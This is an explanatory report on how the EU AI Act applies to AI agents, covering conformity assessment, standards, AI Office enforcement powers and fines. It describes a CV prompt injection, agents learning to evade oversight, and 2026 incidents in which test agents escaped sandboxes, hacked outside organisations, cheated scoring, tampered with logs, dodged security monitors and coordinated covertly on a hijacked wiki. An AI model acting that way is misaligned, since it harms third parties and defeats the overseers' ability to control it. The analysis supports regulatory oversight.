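If the Madrid company decides to sell its agent for recruitment after all, it must meet the requirements below before release once the rules apply in December 2027. The last column lists the draft European standards that Nannini and colleagues match to each requirement.

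| Requirement | What it could involve for this agent | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find out how the agent might treat applicants unfairly, and reduce the risk | prEN 18228 |
| Data quality | Check the training and test data for gaps and bias | prEN 18284 and 18283 |
| Logging | Record which CVs the agent opened and which tools it used | prEN 18229-1 |
| Information for deployers | Explain the agent's accuracy and known limits | prEN 18229-1 |
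| Human oversight | Let recruiters understand, override and stop the agent | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Set suitable levels and test whether the agent reaches them | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | Make the agent resistant to instructions hidden in a CV | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | Write procedures for design, testing, changes and staff responsibilities | prEN 18286 |

Some of these requirements are unusually difficult to meet when the product is an agent. An applicant could hide a line of white text in her CV that instructs the agent to rank her first and send her the other applications. Training the model to ignore such text helps but is not reliable. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to enforce limits on an agent's privileges outside the model. In this example, the surrounding software would block any email containing applicants' files, whatever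 text the model produced.

They also warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, can lead an agent to evade human oversight. A stop button may not be enough if the agent has learned to finish its work before anyone would press it. They recommend that a provider start by listing every external action the agent can take, all the data it handles, every system it connects to and everyone it affects. That list would be very hard to complete for an agent sold for any office task.

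The Omnibus makes it easier to test the agent for bias. To check whether the agent disadvantages applicants of a particular ethnic origin, for example, the company needs data that privacy law normally protects strictly. The company may now use such data if no other data would work, but it must keep the data under tight security and delete it afterwards.

The company compiles the results in a technical file that lets an authority judge whether the agent complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form and scale their quality management to their size, but they must still provide the level of protection the Act requires.

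### Two ways to assess it

A recruitment agent follows the Annex VI procedure, called internal control. The Madrid company checks that its quality management complies with the Act and compares its technical file with each requirement. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the agent after release match the file. If it is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking, which can be digital. It then registers itself and the agent in the EU database and can start selling the agent.

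Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. It can demand more evidence or test the agent itself, and in some circumstances it can get access to the training data and the model. If the agent passes, the notified body issues a certificate and carries out periodic audits afterwards.

Most high-risk agents would follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI, because Article 43 prescribes it for seven of the eight sensitive areas, including recruitment, education and access to credit. In the eighth area, biometrics, systems may need a notified body, but providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Agents in regulated products follow the procedure in the law on that product, which sometimes also allows self-assessment.

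Recital 125 explains that lawmakers limited the role of professional certifiers "at least in an initial phase" because they had experience of product safety but not of the different risks of AI. That concern was reasonable, but the provider of a recruitment agent now interprets the requirements, chooses the tests and decides whether it has passed. The company that turns a model into a tool for selecting job applicants doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators, even though a laboratory that signs the Code of Practice normally has to do so for its strongest model.

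Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend Annex VII to the other sensitive areas without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Parliament or the Council could still object. The Commission will have little evidence about internal control until the rules have applied for some time.

Self-assessment creates a record. An executive signs a declaration, and an authority can later compare the provider's file with what the agent does. But the authority doesn't see the file before release unless it asks.

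### Standards that are still in preparation

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. Following these standards will give providers a presumption of compliance, which the Code of Practice does not. The standard on quality management completed its public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, in January 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, the other main standards were still working drafts in early 2026 and had not reached that stage. The two organisations aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote in the enquiry. The European Parliament and Council cite the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

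The missing standards affect the two routes differently. A provider of biometric systems must go to a notified body if it has neither a harmonised standard nor common specifications to apply. The provider of a recruitment agent still assesses itself, but against requirements as general as "appropriate" accuracy. It has more freedom to decide what satisfies them, but less protection if an authority later disagrees.

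The finished standards may not help much with agents. Nannini and colleagues cite a report by the Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Researchers have since catalogued ways to attack agents, but their findings came too late for the working draft on cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues are more hopeful because the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy. They also note that in early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

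### Notified bodies

Only an organisation designated under the AI Act can normally act as a notified body for AI, and only for the kinds of system its designation covers. The European Parliament and Council did not add the list of codes defining those kinds until July 2026, so the designation system was still incomplete almost two years after the Act entered into force. They also acknowledge that member states have been slow to set up conformity assessment arrangements.

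The new list is one of the few places where the Act mentions agents. It puts "Agentic AI" in a category for emerging technologies that no other code covers. But it also has a code for systems built on general-purpose models, which would include most agents, so a notified body that wants to assess agents would be wise to apply for both. Other codes cover biometrics and regulated products. No code covers recruitment or credit, because the Act gives notified bodies no role in those areas.

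Organisations that already certify products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for now, if their existing designation included checks on their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The article sets only this deadline for applications, but a recital describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. Read strictly, the recital would end the power about six months before the rules on AI in those products apply, so the article's version makes more sense.

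### The Commission's new role before release

The Omnibus appears to introduce something close to approval by a public authority. The new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for testing and assessing certain high-risk systems before release. The provider applies to the Commission, which must verify that the system meets the requirements and may enter the market.

The Commission "shall entrust" this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and charge the provider directly. It can withdraw the task from a body that performs badly. The main difference from the usual procedure seems to be that the provider no longer chooses its assessor. This is an improvement, because a notified body that depends on a provider for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

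However, the rule applies only if a system meets three conditions. It must be high-risk, it must need a third-party assessment, and it must fall under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. That supervision mainly covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It does not normally extend to regulated products, which are the largest group that needs outside assessment. What remains is almost entirely biometric:

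| Agent | High-risk? | Third-party assessment? | Commission responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's coding agent | Normally no | No | No |
| A laboratory's recruitment agent | Yes | No | No |
| A laboratory's telephone agent that detects callers' emotions from their voices | Yes | Yes, unless it fully applies the standards | Yes, if a third party is needed |
| The same telephone agent from a start-up that rents the model | Yes | Yes, unless it fully applies the standards | No |
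| A laboratory's diagnostic agent, sold as a medical device | Usually | Usually | No |

The rule would not apply to an agent that detected emotions only from what people typed, because the meaning of a text is not biometric data. Once harmonised standards are available, the laboratory could also avoid the Commission's assessment of its telephone agent by following those standards in full and choosing internal control.

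The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. The exclusion for regulated products does not apply to these systems, so a medical agent built into such a platform could in principle need the Commission's assessment, though such cases should be rare.

The draft guidelines could widen the rule unexpectedly. If a laboratory sells a general-purpose agent that can see and hear, and does not consistently exclude biometric uses, the Commission might treat emotion recognition as part of the agent's intended purpose. One of the most widely used assistants in Europe might then need an outside assessment before release. Laboratories can prevent this by excluding such uses in all their material. Assuming they do, the rule will probably apply to a handful of specialised agents and none of the general-purpose ones that prompted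 concern about powerful AI.

### Rules for every agent

An agent that is not high-risk must still comply with the bans in Article 5. An office agent may not infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices during meetings, except for medical or safety reasons. The telephone agent above would be illegal if the call centre also used it to monitor the moods of its own staff.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not release a system intended for this purpose. Nor may it release a general system if three things are true:

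- the system's design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible;
- users can obtain it without significant technical changes;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The European Parliament and Council give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider has to plan for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, such as a cleverly worded request, but not for someone who substantially rebuilds the system. If people report misuse, the provider must correct it.

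The Madrid company's office agent can edit photographs, so the company has to test whether it would undress a colleague in a picture and add safeguards if it would. The ban doesn't say whether an agent "generates" an image when it passes the request to another company's image tool. Since the test covers the system's architecture and capabilities, a provider that connected such a tool would be unwise to assume that only the tool's maker is responsible.

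Under the ban, providers of ordinary AI systems must have reasonable safeguards in place before release, whatever they say about the system's purpose. No official checks the safeguards in advance, but a provider that releases a system without them breaks the law. The Act has no comparable rule for many other foreseeable failures, such as an agent that pays fraudulent websites.

Article 50 adds the transparency duties. The Commission issued draft guidelines on them in May, according to *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) by NSF, a testing and certification organisation. The final guidelines followed on 20 July (Piñeiro, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, 2026). A provider must design a system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent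 may interact with strangers as well as its user. If the travel agent telephones a hotel to change a booking, the customer knows it is a machine but the receptionist may not, so the provider should build in a disclosure for the receptionist too.

Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, with exceptions such as routine editing. Those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. If an agent writes emails and reports, the marking has to work in every program where the agent writes text.

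The Omnibus also weakened a duty on all providers and deployers. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

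## Who enforces the duties, and with what powers

National authorities deal with the Madrid company if its office agent breaks the rules, but the AI Office in Brussels handles the case if the fault lies in the laboratory's model. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a "hybrid enforcement model". The AI Office also has separate powers over models and over AI systems, and its powers over systems are in some ways stronger.

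### Who supervises which agent

Only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and under *Article 88* (activeMind.legal) it must entrust this work to the AI Office. Since the AI Omnibus rewrote Article 75, the AI Office is the sole supervisor of an AI system if the same company or group made both the system and its model, or if the system is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine.

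PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) counts Instagram, YouTube, LinkedIn and Google Search among these platforms and search engines.

The European Parliament and Council left some systems to national authorities even when one company makes both the model and the system. These are systems related to regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The exceptions do not apply to the large platforms.

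| Agent | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| A laboratory's office agent, built on its own model | AI Office |
| The same agent from a sister company in the laboratory's group | AI Office |
| The Madrid company's agent, built on a rented model | National authorities |
| A laboratory's agent for keeping a power grid safe | National authorities |
| A shopping agent built into a very large platform, whoever made the model | AI Office |
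| An agent that an EU institution puts into service for its own staff | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The AI Office's exclusive role covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the accounting firm in Lyon uses a laboratory's own agent, the AI Office supervises the laboratory and French authorities supervise the firm.

Outside the platforms, an agent's supervisor depends mostly on who made its model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the agent is. Two nearly identical coding agents can have different supervisors because one company trained its own model and the other uses another company's. But the arrangement lets a single authority examine both the model and the surrounding software in a laboratory's product, which helps when nobody knows which one caused a fault.

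The authorities have to cooperate on the Madrid company's agent. A national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model if the authority's own work requires it. The Future of Life Institute adds that if an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office must provide that information.

### Dialogues and requests for information

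The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" for the AI Office and says the office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. The law sets no condition for holding a dialogue, but the company largely decides how much to disclose. Providers have a general duty to cooperate with the Commission, though a breach would be hard to prove from one unhelpful meeting. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The AI Office had no power to compel companies to give access at that time.

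Since August, the European Commission has been able to use *Article 91* to request the documentation that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

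Before a request or any of the stronger measures, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue", a more formal version of the same conversation.

The Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for models released before August 2025, because these models have a later deadline. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, advises providers to record which of their models qualify for the later deadline and why.

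### Testing the model

The AI Office can also run its own evaluation of a model after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate models with systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts.

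Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says the Office's powers to request information, evaluate models and order measures are designed to escalate in that order. A cautious official would follow that order, but the law only partly requires it. The AI Office can investigate systemic risk without first requesting documents, so after a serious incident it could go straight to testing the model.

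The European Commission's rules of procedure, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand the source code and weights of a model it is testing, access to the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it works. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can access. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the officials' activity, so that the provider cannot work out what they are testing for. These powers give officials much better testing conditions than a customer gets through an API, and make it harder for a provider to show them only what it wants them to see.

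The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly or select others through an open call. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably sensible while few people can do this work. The provider may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

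### Orders to change or withdraw a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* refers to "requests" for measures, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one, so these requests are effectively orders.

| What the Commission can order | Condition, besides being "necessary and appropriate" |
|---|---|
| Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None stated |
| Measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it |
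| Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it | None stated |

The law's text requires the Commission to evaluate a model before ordering better safeguards, but not before ordering the model off the market. The Commission would still be unwise to order a withdrawal without an evaluation. The Court of Justice can review every decision, and the Commission would struggle to show that a withdrawal was necessary if it had never tested the model or considered milder measures.

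The Commission's power to order compliance under Article 93 covers documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties on evaluation, systemic risk, incidents and security. The Commission can fine a laboratory that fails to report a serious incident, but Article 93 does not expressly let it order the laboratory to send the report. Perhaps the drafters thought that the power to order risk reduction would be enough for Article 55, but that power is less suited to making a laboratory file a report than to making it add a safeguard.

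A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering its own measures to reduce the risk. If the provider makes the offer during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by promising to change their conduct. Settling is faster than litigation, but the result depends on how precise the promises are.

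### Fines, and the price of silence

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine requires intent or negligence. There are four separate grounds:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it wrongly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- refusing access to the model for an evaluation.

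The Commission can therefore fine a provider for ignoring its questions even if the provider's model is safe. The maximum fine on each of the four grounds is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the maximum were lower for ignoring questions than for breaching the safety duties, a company with something to hide would have a reason not to answer.

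| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies and takes a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. For the company with €300 million, it is 5%. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, small mid-cap companies (those just too large to count as small or medium-sized) face whichever ceiling is lower, but Article 101 has no such rule. A small mid-cap company with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million for most breaches involving its agent, but up to €15 million if it also provides the model. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so this company would not necessarily pay the maximum.

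In the earlier example of the €50 billion accident, a company gained €90 million by skipping a precaution. A fine of €600 million would remove that gain if the chance of discovery were above 15%, but a fine of €15 million would not remove it even if discovery were certain. For the smaller company, the threat of losing the European market has to provide most of the deterrence.

Christoph points out that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, and EU data protection law up to 4%. He calculates that even a 3% fine could cost Alphabet more than €9 billion.

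Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider receives redacted copies of the documents mentioned in the findings. Normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file without redactions. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. No deadline requires the Commission to finish a case sooner. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

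### How the AI Office hears of a problem

The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, but it will often depend on others to notice problems. The Scientific Panel can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* reproduces the voting rule, a simple majority of the members (31 votes if all 60 seats are filled). The AI Office has two weeks after an alert to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider.

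Companies and individuals have three other channels:

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints by downstream providers | Companies that build systems on somebody else's model | The model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Models, and systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes, if they wish |

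The Madrid company could use the channel for downstream providers if the laboratory refused to describe the model's limits. It would have to explain its case, sign the form and give its name. If the Commission opened proceedings and then wanted to close them without a decision on a fine, the company could comment first. PPC Land notes that the laboratory can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps the file's personal data for ten years after closing the case. A start-up whose whole product runs on one laboratory's model will think hard before complaining about that laboratory. Burnat and Davidson's point about locked-in customers applies here too.

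An ordinary user can complain to the AI Office about a laboratory's agent, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes complaints about the duties that apply to the model. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a user could instead complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account and can ask the Commission to act. The authority does not have to pass the complaint on, however, and the institute concedes that its reading still needs to be confirmed in practice.

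The whistleblower tool is more promising for problems inside a laboratory. Pingen reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) that the AI Office opened it in November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, among others. They can answer officials' follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), so whistleblowers had to rely mainly on anonymity for the first eight months.

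### Powers over the agent itself

When the AI Office supervises an agent rather than a model, it has the powers of a market surveillance authority. These powers come from the law on ordinary products, and the Omnibus adapted them in the new Articles 75a to 75d. The AI Office can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but it can use many of its powers before opening one. It can send a simple request for information, which the company may decline to answer, or require the information through a binding decision.

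It can also inspect a company's premises in the EU. Officials may examine and copy records, question staff, and seal rooms and files. If the company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary.

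The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable right to enter a laboratory to investigate its model. But the AI Office may use information from an inspection for any purpose under the Act, which appears to include a case about the model. An inspection of the laboratory's Dublin office to investigate an agent could therefore produce evidence about the agent's underlying model. The laboratory would object if the agent were plainly a pretext, and officials cannot enter its headquarters in California.

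As with models, a company can offer commitments and the AI Office can make them binding, but for systems the commitments are not limited to systemic risks. The AI Office can reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments or the decision was based on wrong information. It must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and penalties, and name the company. For fines on model providers, Article 101 only requires the Commission to inform the Board "as appropriate".

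The AI Office can also impose penalties for each day that a company fails to submit to an inspection, answer a binding request or carry out an order. The limit is 5% of average daily income or turnover. Read very literally, the clause could mean 5% of annual turnover every day, which nobody can have intended. Based on turnover, the company with €20 billion would pay up to about €2.7 million a day and the one with €300 million up to about €41,000. After 30 days, they would owe up to about €82 million and €1.2 million respectively. It is doubtful that the Commission can impose such penalties on model providers, because Article 101 mentions them when it explains how to set the amount but grants only a power to impose fines.

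The ceilings for fines on AI systems give companies an incentive to mislead regulators rather than ignore them. A company that ignores a binding request for information risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, while one that sends a misleading answer risks up to 1% or €7.5 million. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, those ceilings are €600 million and €200 million. The ceiling for misleading answers about a model makes more sense, because it is the full €600 million.

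National authorities that suspect a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can send the Office a reasoned request. Within four months, the Office must reply that it intends to act or explain why it will not. Four months is a long time for an agent that changes every few weeks, and the deadline covers only the reply. When a national request concerns a model, the Office has no deadline.

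Until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, the AI Office can use these powers against agents mainly to enforce the bans and the transparency rules. For example, it could search a laboratory's office because an agent did not disclose that it was a machine, but not because the agent handled money carelessly.

### Which powers work before release

Nearly all the powers over models are directed at a "provider", and a laboratory with an unreleased model could say that it is not yet that model's provider. If the broad reading of internal use were correct, first use in Dublin would settle the matter and all the powers would be available. On the narrower reading, they differ:

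| Power or channel | Available before the model reaches the EU market? |
|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Yes, if the company is willing |
| Whistleblower report | Yes, in practice |
| Scientific Panel alert | Probably, but it only leads to the other powers |
| Request for information | Probably, if the company already has another model on the EU market; otherwise doubtful |
| Evaluation | Unclear |
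| Order to comply or reduce risk | Doubtful |
| Order to restrict availability | Unclear |
| Order to withdraw or recall | No, because there is nothing to withdraw |
| Interim order to keep the model off the market | Yes on its wording, but open to challenge |
| Fine for failing to notify | Probably |
| Complaint by a downstream provider | No |

Of the Commission's formal powers, the power to request information has the strongest case for use before release. The Commission can ask for whatever it needs to assess a provider's compliance, and a laboratory with models on sale already has continuing duties. If tests of its next model reveal a danger that the current one may share, the Commission has a good reason to ask for the results. The duty to notify the Commission of a large training run also arises before release, and it would be of little use if officials could not check the figures.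 The Future of Life Institute thinks that fines for breaking "the relevant provisions" probably cover breaches of this duty.

The AI Act can be read either way on whether the Commission may evaluate a model before its release. The Next Web states that the Commission can demand to do so, but Article 92 does not say this. The article allows an investigation of systemic risks without expressly requiring that the model be on the market. However, it obliges "the providers" of the model to grant access, and a laboratory that has not released its model could deny being one. The laboratory could also invoke the exclusion for models still in research and development. Recital 97, as gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes it, limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, so a laboratory whose staff also use the unreleased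 model to run its commercial services could not easily rely on it.

The clearest wording is in Article 5(3) of the rules of procedure, which lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and there must be a prima facie infringement (one that appears likely on a first look).

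A laboratory could challenge such an order by arguing that it had broken no rule if its duties had not yet begun, although a failure to notify might count as a breach. It could also argue that the provision is meant for models already on sale, since a company makes a model available each time it supplies it to another customer. Its best argument is that the Commission had no power to create such orders. The Commission adopted these rules under Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which let it settle the detailed arrangements for evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim orders, and one would not expect a regulation on procedure to create a power to block a product. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that an interim order merely does so sooner. That reply is plausible, but only the Court can decide whether it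 is right.

The powers over AI systems begin at release or first use, so they could apply to an agent used internally in Dublin before the powers over its model do. Before release, an authority can work with a provider in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing new systems. The AI Office may now set one up for the systems it supervises, but companies choose whether to take part. A few biometric systems also need a pre-release assessment, which the Commission now oversees.

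Suppose the laboratory in the earlier calendar finishes its evaluation on 28 May 2027 and plans to release its model on 15 June. On 31 May, an employee reports anonymously that the executives intend to ignore an alarming result. The AI Office can telephone the laboratory that afternoon and can probably send a formal request with a short deadline. The Commission could not impose a fine before release, because the laboratory would have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Scientific Panel would need a majority to issue an alert, and the AI Office would have to consult the Board and then gain access to the model before evaluating it. If the laboratory refused to wait, the Commission would need an interim order to stop the release. However, Article 101 allows a fine for disobeying a measure under Article 93 but does not mention disobeying an interim order.

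## The laboratory incidents of 2026 and the first use of these powers

The Commission has not yet ordered anyone to hold back a model. In the first four months of enforcement, it sent requests for information and used none of its stronger powers, although it had serious cases to consider from the start. In late July 2026, days before the powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also taken over a disused German wiki.

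### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, broken into Hugging Face and taken solutions to the test from its database. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and announced it the week before.

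The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable prototype for internal research. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, calls the prototype the main driver of the attack. It also says that OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, a detail that matters a great deal for the law.

OpenAI had about six weeks' warning of the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later wrote that such signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The agents went on to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copy four private code repositories.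 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that on 19 July, six days after what OpenAI counts as the end of the attack, agents began a separate intrusion that gave them administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools did not work. Neither Hugging Face nor any customer could have corrected that, because only the provider controls the training.

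### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, not the one or two that people had first assumed. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised.

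*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. The Next Web reports that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. Attentive staff therefore had a fair chance of catching them. Staff did notice something on 27 June, but they let the test continue.

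Press reports differ on the dates of the attack because OpenAI and the investigators used different start dates. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warning in late May.

The three investigators had six days, which was too little time to read everything. Semafor reports that they collected roughly 1,300 transcripts, with about as much text as 10,000 novels, and had to use AI to analyse them. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. That makes the findings on the agents' behaviour fairly credible. But the investigators were studying how the agents reasoned and cooperated, not whether OpenAI had broken a legal duty, so it would be wrong to cite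 them as having cleared or convicted the company.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the immediate lesson is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel worries more about training, which it thinks can now produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to test for such behaviour.

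### Three break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet in three cases and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents involved an outside partner's test environment.

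The Anthropic breaches involved three models, although press reports often mention only one. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, they were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three mistook the systems they had entered for part of the simulation. The OpenAI case looks worse in this respect, because some of its agents appear to have recognised that their actions were illegitimate.

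The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, so Anthropic failed to notice it for about three months. It acted quickly once it started its review on 23 July. It suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day, had identified the three incidents by 24 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is the right attitude for a company that shares a test environment with a partner. The Code of Practice normally requires laboratories to bring in outside evaluators, so the question of who must keep the test environment closed will come up again. METR and Redwood's joint investigation covered only the OpenAI case, and the public account of Anthropic's incidents is based on the company's own review.

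Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release.

### The German wiki

The third case involved no obvious damage. For two months, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki, wrote roughly 18,000 posts there and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that this happened in the spring and that outside researchers discovered it. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued something their makers did not intend, and promised a framework for disclosing such events. Reuters had already established that the company's leadership knew about the incident weeks earlier.

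| Incident | When the company knew | When it told the Commission | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | First sign in late May, alert on 27 June, attack in July | Before its own announcement, on an undisclosed date | 21 July |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | 23 to 24 July; the earliest took place in April | Before its own announcement, on an undisclosed date | 30 July |
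| German wiki | Weeks before 5 September | Undisclosed; the Commission confirmed a report in September | 5 September |

The dates in the third column come from Commission officials. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. It is unclear how quickly OpenAI did so, because Hugging Face had announced the attack days before OpenAI did, and the officials did not specify which announcement they meant.

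Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice, which gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If Anthropic first learned on 24 July that its models were involved, its report was due by 29 July. The briefing to officials before the announcement on 30 July may have met that deadline, but it could also have come too late, and it may not count as a report.

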